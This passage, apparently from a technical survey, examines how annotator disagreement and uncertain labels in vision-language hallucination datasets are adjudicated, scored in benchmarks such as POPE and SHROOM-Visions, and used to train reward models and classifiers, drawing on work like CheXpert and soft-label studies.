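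Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 37.6% of the items. That figure seems to include any item where an annotator did not uphold an explanation, even if another annotator still defended the same label. Under their stricter definition, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, or about 15%. That rate is high for careful annotators, but the items were unusually contentious.

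VariErr also tests the common practice of treating rare labels as errors. The researchers had votes from 100 crowd workers on the same items. Of the 100 labels with the least support from that crowd, only 35 were errors. Of the 100 labels whose explanations the other three annotators had accepted the fewest times, 47 were errors. A few people who read the explanations thus found more errors than a large crowd that only voted, but more than half of the labels flagged this way were not errors.

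People may also be too slow to give up a cautious label. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed at least one of the two tests, peers rejected 92 that the people who wrote them still accepted. Projects that label hallucinations should watch for the same pattern with "open", because annotators can easily defend it by saying that they can't be sure.

Because annotators see everyone's explanations before they judge their own, a well-written argument may persuade them to drop a defensible label, and some people never admit a mistake. The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or nearly 20 minutes of work per item for the four of them combined. A project with thousands of captions could apply it to a sample of disputed claims. If the task involves images, annotators should see the picture again at full size, since they will not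 notice the collar by rereading only the explanations.

### Discuss what remains, then adjudicate

Discussion can uncover evidence that one person missed, but it can also pressure someone into giving up a valid minority view. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tried to limit that pressure in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Crowd workers first labeled texts alone, then discussed disputed texts over two rounds in anonymous groups of three with one dissenter. Afterward, each worker privately chose one of the two original labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same original label.

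The tasks were to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Some workers dropped out, which left 308 groups. Three reasons for disagreement made a resolution less likely. The last column, based on the published statistical model, compares a group where everyone gave the reason with one where nobody did.

| Reason for disagreement | Odds of resolving the case |
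|---|---|
| The case is subjective | About one-ninth |
| The evidence is contradictory | About one-quarter |
| People define the category differently | About one-quarter |

The workers chose these reasons after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Even so, the workers' remarks fit the distinction between error and variation. Some reported that the group had pointed out "things in the sentence that were overlooked by others" or had gone back to the official definition. Others thought the answer depended on how people view sarcasm.

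Workers were poor at predicting which texts would cause disagreement. They were right 61% of the time for the sentences about places, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than chance for sarcasm. Projects therefore need several independent labels to find disputed items and can't rely on one annotator to flag them.

Discussion can work extremely well when a task has correct answers. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowd workers argue over several turns about the specific reasons behind each other's answers. On a word association task, it raised individual workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. But persuasion helps only when the persuasive worker is right. In a discussion of whether the dog is happy, workers might all agree on a label because one of them argued best.

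*Judgment Sieve* (2023) offers a better goal for such cases, which is to write a guideline for similar future cases. It separates disagreement between people from ambiguity in the item, and sends only cases that are mainly disagreement to a discussion. The participants write the guideline there and do not have to reach a verdict on the item. After arguing about the dog, for example, annotators might propose that a caption may describe an animal as playful but not as happy, unless the project accepts ordinary inferences about mood.

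Adjudication comes last. The adjudicator should not simply pick the most convincing label, because for many disputed items more than one is defensible.

| What the earlier steps found | What the adjudicator should do |
|---|---|
| The annotator withdraws the label after looking again | Correct it |
| The annotator defends it, but the guidelines or the image rule it out | Correct it and explain the rule |
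| The annotators judged different claims in one sentence | Split the sentence and have it labeled again |
| An expert or a reference work could settle the matter | Look it up |
| The labels depend on an undefined word or an unstated rule | Write the rule and recheck earlier items, or accept both labels |
| Each label still has a defensible reason | Keep the labels, the votes and the reasons |

Adjudicators can share the annotators' expectations, so they should also review some unanimous items, ideally before they see the labels. They should keep the original votes even after correcting an item, because a later change to the guidelines may make a rejected label correct.

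## Scoring models on items without a single answer

After adjudication, some items still have more than one defensible label, and benchmark builders have to decide how to score them. Suppose a photograph shows a teddy bear on a bed and the question is "Is there a bear in the image?" Six of ten annotators say yes and four say no. The table shows the scores three possible answers would get under four treatments of the item.

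| Treatment | "Yes" | "No" | "Only if a toy counts" | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force a label (here "yes") | 1 | 0 | 0 | Agreement with whoever chose the label |
| Drop the item | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Performance on clear items |
| Weight by annotator shares | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Agreement with the annotators' votes |
| Make "cannot be determined" correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | Recognition that the item is open |

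If an answer's score is the share of annotators who gave it, a model scores highest by always giving the most popular answer, so expressing doubt doesn't help it. Even a model that does this every time averages only 0.6 on items like this one. Making "cannot be determined" the correct answer does reward doubt, but a model could then score well by giving that answer to every item, so the benchmark also needs items with clear answers.

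### Relabeling POPE

POPE, a widely used benchmark from 2023, labels every question "yes" or "no", with no label for unclear cases. Each question is about whether a named object is in a photograph, and the answers come from COCO's object labels. Each of the 500 photographs has three questions with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no". The benchmark's three versions differ only in how they choose the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" version, from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph.

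To find out how reliable these answers are, *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs by consensus, choosing "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels included parsley labeled as broccoli and a scooter labeled as a motorcycle. The wrong "no" labels included ones for people in the background and a strip of carrot in a coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depended on questions of definition that COCO's annotators had answered inconsistently, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear or an airport vehicle is a car.

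Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both versions. They ranked the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that it finds.

| Model | Rank and F1 on POPE | Rank and F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1st, 90.1% | 10th, 91.3% |
| Ovis2-8B | 2nd, 90.0% | 3rd, 94.1% |
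| Ovis2-4B | 3rd, 89.9% | 1st, 94.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12th, 88.7% | 2nd, 94.1% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14th, 87.4% | 4th, 92.9% |

InternVL2.5-26B fell nine places even though its score rose, because other models gained more. The top ten models on POPE were only 1.3 points apart, so small score changes could reorder them.

The models that gained most on RePOPE tended to say "yes" less often. On POPE, a model loses points for saying that there is no broccoli in a picture of parsley. InternVL2.5-78B answered "no" to 254 of the 1,500 questions that POPE labels "yes", but on RePOPE it missed only about 78 present objects. InternVL2.5-26B had missed only 98 on POPE, so it had less to gain.

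These results don't show how much of the reordering came from ambiguous items, because Neuhaus and Hein corrected errors and removed ambiguous questions at the same time. Their percentages work out to about 272 questions removed and 165 corrected per 3,000. The corrections may still have changed the ranking more, even though they affected fewer questions. Scoring the models twice more, once with only the corrections and once with only the removals, would separate the two effects.

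An earlier revision, POPE-R, has the same limitation. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) corrected errors such as a plate labeled as a bowl, and filtered out cases that people could not judge. For example, people could not tell whether a table with a bag on it and no food was a dining table.

Dropping such items, as HalDec-Bench does with its "unknown" sentences, hides how models behave on the items people find hardest. It also affects some parts of a benchmark more than others. Neuhaus and Hein removed 7.3% of the "no" questions from the adversarial version but only 1.3% from the random one. If one model calls every teddy bear a bear and another calls it a toy, their scores on the remaining questions won't show the difference. Benchmark creators can avoid this by publishing the doubtful items as a separate set,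 with the models' answers.

### Scoring against annotators' shares

Annotator shares can also be used to score programs that detect hallucinations in other models' answers. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built such programs and tested them on about 4,900 answers from SHEEP. The program gives the probability that each character of an answer belongs to a hallucination. The target is the share of annotators, usually three in total, who marked that character. The program must also name the type of hallucination.

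*Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by one of the teams, gives the example of the answer "There are five apples and a banana" about a picture with exactly three apples. Suppose the picture also contains a yellow blur that could be a banana, and all three annotators mark "five" but only one marks "a banana". The targets are then 1 for the characters in "five", 1/3 for those in "a banana" and 0 for the rest.

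The competition used three scores:

- **Correlation** compares two rankings of the characters, one by the program's probabilities and one by the annotators' shares.
- **Correlation by type** does the same for each type of hallucination separately and averages the results.
- **Overlap** divides the number of characters that both the program and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. Any probability above 0 counts as a mark.

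The next table applies the correlation and overlap formulas to four programs that differ only in their probabilities for the two phrases.

| Probability for "five" | Probability for "a banana" | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The program in the last row agrees with the majority of annotators about both phrases but gets the lowest scores. Marking the doubtful banana as confidently as the wrong number barely lowers the scores. Overlap does not reflect the size of the vote shares, since one vote counts as much as three.

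The second row shows another weakness of the correlation score, which is that it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Vázquez and colleagues describe it as rewarding well-calibrated confidence, but a program that rates "five" as almost certainly correct can still get a perfect score. Measuring the average difference between the program's probabilities and the annotators' shares would detect this.

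In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) found that 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters in this dataset, depending on the language, were marked by only one of three annotators. Some of these single marks covered correct place names that were hard to verify from the picture. Because single marks were so common, the team combined the judgments of five AI models and kept any character that at least two of them flagged. Requiring three models lowered every score in all four languages.

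Not all of these single votes should be dismissed as mistakes. On average, 0.11 annotators marked each character that none of the five models flagged, and 2.07 marked each character that all five flagged. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that disagreement among models tracks disagreement among people. But four of the five models had trained on these annotations, so they may also have learned the annotators' habits.

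Ehsan and colleagues' program had the highest correlation in three languages. A team called TÜRKSAT had the highest in English.

| Language | Team | Correlation | Correlation by type | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | TÜRKSAT | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| French | Vroom-Vroom | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Italian | Vroom-Vroom | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Chinese | Vroom-Vroom | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

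Averaged over the four languages, the best scores were 0.58 for correlation, 0.46 for correlation by type and 0.51 for overlap. Part of any such score comes from answers in which no annotator marked anything. A program that never marks a hallucination scored 0.155 in English and about 0.255 in Chinese on all three measures, because it is right about those answers. Reporting results for those answers separately would show how much of a program's score comes from marking nothing.

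The rankings are also uncertain. Vázquez and colleagues drew 25,000 random resamples of the test answers and ranked the teams on each. In 95% of the resamples, TÜRKSAT's English rank on correlation by type fell anywhere from 1st to 10th. A lead of one or two points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one program is better than another.

### When guessing pays

Scoring rules also affect how often models guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and an abstention such as "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, it earns on average

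p − (1 − p)c.

This is more than 0, and therefore better than abstaining, when

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being correct is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, which scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is then never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular language model benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimizing models for such benchmarks teaches them to guess.

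A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if abstaining loses no points. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a medical benchmark, Med-HALT, that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.25 for a wrong one. On a question with four options, a blind guess is correct 25% of the time, so guessing still earns a positive score on average. The published formula also has no separate value for abstaining. If the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong, any guess scores at least as well as abstaining.

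Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), expresses the same incentive as a reward for abstaining. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 for an error sets the same threshold for answering as a 3-point penalty for an error.

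That paper also shows how scoring by accuracy can discourage an improvement. The researchers had four leading models answer each factual question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have left out the consistency check.

These experiments used text, but the calculation also applies to images. The third character of the license plate could equally be an 8 or a B, so a model that picks one reading has a 50% chance of being correct. It averages 0.5 points under ordinary accuracy, 0 with a 1-point penalty for errors, and −1 with a 3-point penalty.

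The threshold makes less sense for vague categories. If a vessel is halfway between a vase and a bowl, the model's "chance of being correct" is only its chance of matching the label someone chose. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some ambiguity depends on what the user meant, which a grader cannot judge from the question and answer alone. It also calls the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

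### "I don't know" and "the image doesn't show it"

A benchmark can score "I don't know" and "the image doesn't show it" differently, because the first describes the model and the second is a claim about the image. If a model is asked whether a child is smiling, "the image doesn't show it" is correct when the child is seen from behind but wrong when the child is grinning at the camera. An annotator's "unsure" and "neutral" differ in the same way.

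| Response | The image settles the question | The image does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct specific answer | 1 | Does not arise |
| Any other specific answer | −c | −c |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "The image doesn't show it" | −c | 1 |

Under these rules, a model does best by choosing the claim most likely to be correct if its probability is above c ÷ (1 + c), and abstaining otherwise. Suppose an error loses 1 point, which makes the threshold 50%, and the child's face is badly blurred in the model's copy of the photograph. The model assigns a 45% probability to the child smiling, 15% to the child not smiling, and 40% to even the original photograph not showing which is true. None of these is above 50%, so "I don't know" is the best answer. For the child seen from behind, the model may assign a 95% probability to the claim that the image doesn't settle the question, and it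 should choose that claim.

A model's score also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. A model that always answers "the image doesn't show it" scores above zero on average if that share is above c ÷ (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, such a model would average 0.4 points on a benchmark in which 70% of the questions are unanswerable.

### Grading the response to ambiguity

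Some newer benchmarks grade how a model handles a doubtful question. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) rates from 1 to 5 how firmly a model asserts something unsupported, and counts scores of 3 or more as hallucinations. A tentative claim gets a 3, a confident false one gets a 4, and one with several made-up details gets a 5. The AI judge is given only the question and the response, which works because the correct answer is always that the thing is absent.

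That scale would need to change for open claims, because a judge without the image can't tell whether a hedge such as "It might be a dog" fits the evidence.

*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) grades a wider choice of responses. Its 3,600 test questions about COCO photographs are divided equally among four levels of ambiguity. The table shows how often two models chose the benchmark's preferred response. The small model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training on similar questions.

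| Level and example | Preferred response | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with the strategies explained | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: "What food is on the baking tray?" (one tray) | Answer | 89.7% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| 1: "What toppings are on this?" (one hot dog) | Work out what "this" means and answer | 0.7% | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| 2: "What is this player doing right now?" (two players) | Answer for both | 0.3% | 10.7% | 82.2% |
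| 3: "What shape is this furniture?" (many pieces) | Ask which one | 0.8% | 4.8% | 86.3% |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, nearly always recognized when video frames did not settle the order of events.

The scores for Level 1 probably exaggerate the problem. The reference answer to the hot dog question explains that "this" refers to the hot dog before listing the toppings. A model that answers only "mustard and ketchup" has understood the question, but its response appears to count as the Level 0 strategy. Jang and Kim treated Levels 0 and 1 as one strategy, answering directly, when they asked people how they would respond. The scores for Levels 2 and 3 are better evidence that GPT-5 picked one object when it should have mentioned several or asked.

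Choosing the preferred response doesn't guarantee that it is true. GPT-5's answers were faithful to the image 98.4% of the time without special instructions, compared with 81.1% for the trained small model. Jang and Kim report preference and faithfulness separately, so readers can see a weakness in either one that a combined score could hide.

Most of the ambiguity in *AQuA* comes from the question rather than the image, so a model can resolve it by asking the user. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models respond when the image lacks the answer.

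People did not always agree with the benchmark about the best response. Jang and Kim had three annotators choose a strategy for each of 200 test questions. Their choices matched the benchmark for 98 of the 100 questions at Levels 0 and 1, but for only 64 of the 100 at Levels 2 and 3. With three or four possible objects, for instance, some people preferred to list them all and others to ask for clarification. They disagreed even though Jang and Kim had already discarded every question that either of two other annotators rejected.

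The preferred response can therefore be as debatable as the label it replaces. A fairer score for those questions would accept either listing or asking, as long as the model describes the objects correctly.

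## Training reward models on uncertain labels

Developers can also train a model on the labels, which influences it more directly than benchmark scores do. To do this, they have to turn every label into a number, including labels from annotators who could not tell whether the model had hallucinated, and these numbers affect what the model learns to write.

### From marked claims to a training signal

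A reward model can score captions that nobody has labeled. In experiments from 2023, Gunjal and colleagues made one out of InstructBLIP, the vision-language model that had written the captions in M-HalDetect. They replaced its output layer with one that assigns a label to each sentence. A caption's score is

score = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ log pᵢ,

where n is the number of sentences and pᵢ is the reward model's probability that sentence i contains no hallucination. A perfect score is 0. If the probabilities for two sentences are 0.9 and 0.5, the caption scores 0.40. Raising the second probability to 0.8 improves the score to 0.16.

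The simplest way to use these scores is to generate many captions for a picture and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Human raters found 71% of the content in InstructBLIP's ordinary captions truthful. This rose to 82% for the highest-scoring of 16 captions and 87% for the highest-scoring of 64. Developers can also use the scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring outputs. The trained model may pick up any bias in the reward model.

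Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It normally uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely. Gunjal and colleagues had labeled segments instead of pairs, so they adapted the method. For a segment y, let x be everything before it, including the image, the prompt and the caption so far. Then

r = log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)],

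where π is the probability of the segment under the model in training and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

- −log σ(βr) for a preferred segment,
- −log σ(−βr) for a rejected segment,
- 0 for a neutral segment.

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant set to 0.5 in these experiments. At the start, r is 0, so every preferred or rejected segment has a loss of 0.69. If the model becomes twice as likely to write a segment, the loss falls to 0.53 for a preferred segment and rises to 0.88 for a rejected one.

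"Neutral" here means only that the segment adds nothing to the loss, whereas in visual entailment it means that the image neither supports nor contradicts a claim. A neutral segment still remains in the context for later segments, and training on the other segments may change how likely the model is to write it.

### Analysis and doubt in M-HalDetect

Gunjal and colleagues trained a two-label reward model, which merged Analysis into Accurate, and a three-label model, which kept the two labels separate. The two-label model gave low scores to hallucinations but very high scores to subjective analysis. The researchers suspect that recognizing analysis is easier than checking a factual description. A sentence such as "The scene is full of life" would therefore easily earn a high score, and selecting captions with this model would favor interpretation over description.

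The researchers used the three-label model to select captions instead. It labeled 71.4% of sentences correctly, compared with 79.2% for the two-label model, but it had to make a finer distinction. When the researchers merged the three-label model's Accurate and Analysis labels afterward, the two models performed about equally.

Sentences with an Unsure segment counted as inaccurate, so both reward models learned to treat uncertain content as wrong. The segment-level loss leaves out every class that is neither preferred nor rejected, so it apparently ignored Unsure segments. No experiment compared different ways of handling Unsure segments.

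The researchers compared two ways of treating the Analysis label in the segment-level training. The table gives the share of content that human raters found truthful. Temperature controls how random the model's word choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next word.

| Training | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Analysis ignored | 0.83 | 0.75 |
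| Analysis penalized | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that penalizing analysis may have failed because InstructBLIP often ended its captions with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely may have led the model to keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe. If this explanation is right, the result does not show that penalizing subjective claims is harmful in general.

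The raters checked captions of only 50 images. The measure also excludes analysis, so a model could fill its captions with interpretation without lowering its score. The researchers noticed that captions became slightly more generic after training, but did not measure this. InstructBLIP is much weaker than current models, which may not end their captions in the same way.

### What each policy teaches

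Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and has to choose a reward for claims that annotators cannot settle. The table shows the average reward for three kinds of claim. Annotators confirm 45% of the claims about small details, contradict 15% and cannot settle 40%.

| Claim | Doubt counts as wrong | Doubt counts as right | Doubt is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
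| Vague but plainly true ("There are some people") | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small details in the background | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A mood that nobody can check | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If uncertain labels count as wrong, the model loses points on average by mentioning small details, even though three-quarters of the details that annotators could settle were true, so it learns to write vague captions. If uncertain labels count as right, an invented mood scores as high as a plainly true statement and higher than an honest attempt at a detail. Ignoring uncertain labels avoids both incentives, but it gives the model no reason to stop inventing moods.

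Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare these policies directly in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B write several versions of each sentence in a caption, and used two object detectors to check whether the objects it mentioned were in the picture. An object was uncertain if the detectors disagreed. They then trained the model on pairs of sentences, one with an invented object and one without.

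| Treatment of uncertain objects | Captions with an invented object | Object mentions that were invented | General ability (MM-Vet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% | 28.0% | 31.0 |
| Counted as invented | 8.3% | 5.0% | 32.0 |
| Counted as real | 10.3% | 6.9% | 31.8 |
| Ignored | 4.3% | 2.6% | 32.6 |

Ignoring the uncertain objects left roughly half as many hallucinations as either forced label, but all three policies were far better than no training. Two detectors can disagree about an object that any person would recognize, so these results are weaker evidence about claims that people can't settle. The measures also count invented objects but not missing detail, so they would not show whether one policy made the captions vaguer.

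A penalty can also vary with the severity of the error. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave each hallucinated sentence a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes how the viewer understands the scene). They averaged the severity over all sentences, counting correct ones as 0, and multiplied the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by the result. Their full method reduced the hallucination rate by 36.1% on one benchmark and 76.3% on another, compared with the original model.

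A project could use the same weighting for warrant, so that the model is penalized more for an unsupported claim than for a strongly implied one. It should avoid averaging over the whole caption, because averaging gives a six-sentence caption with one major error a weight of only 0.5, half that of a rejected answer in ordinary DPO.

### Uncertain labels on chest X-rays

Medical researchers compared ways to handle uncertain labels several years earlier. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients for *CheXpert*. A rule-based program labeled 14 observations in the radiologists' reports as positive, negative or uncertain. "Uncertain" covered both a radiologist's doubt, as in "may represent mild edema", and unclear wording, as in "heart size is stable", which could describe a normal or an enlarged heart.

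These labels were too common to be a minor problem. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8% of the training cases were uncertain and only 6.8% were positive. The researchers tried five policies:

- **Ignore** leaves uncertain labels out of the loss.
- **Negative** treats them all as negative.
- **Positive** treats them all as positive.
- **Self-training** first trains a model without them, then replaces each one with that model's predicted probability.
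- **Third class** trains the model to predict "uncertain" as a separate answer.

They tested the models on 200 cases that three radiologists had labeled from the images. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, edema here is fluid in the lungs, and a pleural effusion is fluid around them.

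| Policy | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

No policy was best for every condition. The policies' average scores across the five conditions ranged from 0.888 to 0.895, which hides their differences on individual conditions. The gap between the best and worst policy was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly.

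Irvin and colleagues attribute the differences to what radiologists meant when they expressed doubt. Radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" probably meant that it was the likeliest finding, so treating these labels as positive worked well. Many uncertain cases of cardiomegaly were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and the third class worked best for cardiomegaly. The phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation" was also common in reports and made both labels uncertain, but the radiologists who checked the images often found only atelectasis. This could explain why treating uncertain consolidation as positive gave the lowest score, although that difference may be due to chance.

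These explanations are tentative because the researchers came up with them after seeing the results. They still support having hallucination projects record why a label is uncertain. A developer who knows that one claim is strongly implied and another depends on a vague word can treat the two differently in training.

Later work replaced the forced labels with intermediate values. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2019) gave each uncertain label a random value, from 0.55 to 0.85 in one version and from 0 to 0.3 in another. The method in the last column of the table adds a training step that uses the relations between conditions, such as consolidation being a kind of lung opacity.

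| Value of uncertain labels | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with related conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.863 | 0.872 |
| 0 | 0.858 | 0.877 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.872 |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.894 |

Softening the labels helped in all four comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.022. Without the extra step, replacing the label 1 with values from 0.55 to 0.85 raised the cardiomegaly score from 0.780 to 0.834 but lowered the consolidation score from 0.882 to 0.874. Pham and colleagues also report a mean of 0.940, but it comes from combining six networks, so it does not measure the effect of softer labels.

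Random values reduce overconfidence, but they don't distinguish "probably" from "cannot be excluded". Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, converted radiologists' wording into a seven-step scale and gave each step its own target. The five middle targets for "the condition is present" were about 0.08, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 0.92. The targets for definite absence and definite presence were −0.125 and 1.125, which can't be probabilities but push the model harder toward a firm answer.

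Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting model with nine other methods, and it had the highest AUC for 13 of 14 conditions. The other methods differed in other ways too, but in a separate test of the model's components, the graded targets contributed most. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### Training on annotators' shares

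When several people label the same item, the share who chose each label can serve as the training target. Collecting more labels also corrects mistakes in the original ones, so an improvement may come mostly from those corrections rather than from training on the shares. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using pictures of single digits. Some came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and others from a set of artificial digits designed to be ambiguous.

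For each picture, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. In the version reported here, "unsure" counted half as much as "yes". The researchers then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels. They measured the mismatch between a network and the annotators as

mismatch = Σ q log(q ÷ p),

where q is a digit's value in the soft label and p is the probability that the network gives it. A perfect match scores 0. The table shows the results of one network, LeNet, on pictures that annotators had disagreed about.

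| Training labels | Accuracy, MNIST | Mismatch, MNIST | Accuracy, ambiguous digits | Mismatch, ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Soft labels improved accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points over the new majority labels and cut the mismatch by roughly half or more. The smaller mismatch is partly expected, since only the soft-label networks trained on the kind of target the measure uses. Still, these networks matched people's doubts about pictures that were not in the training data.

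The original labels for the ambiguous digits were also soft, but an AI model had produced them. The new annotators' most common answer differed from the model's top answer for about a third of the pictures, and networks trained on the AI labels matched people worst. An AI model's probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for the share of annotators who chose each answer, unless someone has checked that the two agree.

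Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to natural photographs, where objects can hide one another. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) reports a similar benefit on real medical images. Models trained on soft labels had confidence levels closer to their actual accuracy than models trained on single labels. One soft-label model also had the lowest error rate at most referral rates when the least certain cases were referred to a specialist.

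Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on vision-language models in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*. They used two datasets of questions about photographs, VQAv2 and VizWiz, in which ten people answered each question and stated their confidence. Blind people took the VizWiz photographs, which are often blurred.

The researchers first trained models separately on questions with low, medium and high uncertainty. They conclude that the most uncertain questions add little to training or even harm it. Models trained on those questions were the worst at matching the annotators' confidence and scored lowest on a new measure. This measure multiplies ordinary accuracy by the annotators' average confidence in the answer, so even the best available answer gets less credit if people doubted it. The models differed only marginally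 in ordinary accuracy.

Their training method starts with human labels for 5% of the data, discards items that seem highly uncertain, and has the model label the rest. The loss rewards correct answers and draws the model's probabilities toward the human confidence ratings. The next table shows the mismatch between the two, using the same formula as for the digits. For comparison, the researchers also softened the original models' probabilities by a fixed amount after training.

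| Dataset | Model | Original | Softened | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| VQAv2 | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| VQAv2 | InternVL2.5-8B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| VizWiz | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.75 | 2.45 | 1.59 |
| VizWiz | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.35 | 2.52 | 1.28 |
| VizWiz | InternVL2.5-8B | 1.84 | 2.58 | 1.33 |

The new training reduced the mismatch every time, though often only slightly. On VQAv2 it was barely better than softening. Softening increased the mismatch on VizWiz, but the researchers used the same softening setting for every dataset, and adjusting it for each one might have worked better.

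The human confidence ratings seem to have helped. When Lan and colleagues replaced their loss with an ordinary one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence-weighted accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 76.75 to 72.37. Removing the filter for bad machine-made labels lowered it slightly more, to 71.56, so the quality of those labels mattered about as much. None of these tests measured whether the models' wording became more cautious.

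### Rewarding hedges that fit

A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still write "There is a dog" when it should write "There may be a dog". Training it to use the right wording requires rewarding the hedge itself. But if hedged claims rarely count as errors, the model can raise its score by hedging everything.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for captions, guards against this with a penalty for too many hedges. The reward R becomes

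R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, number of hedges − free quota)).

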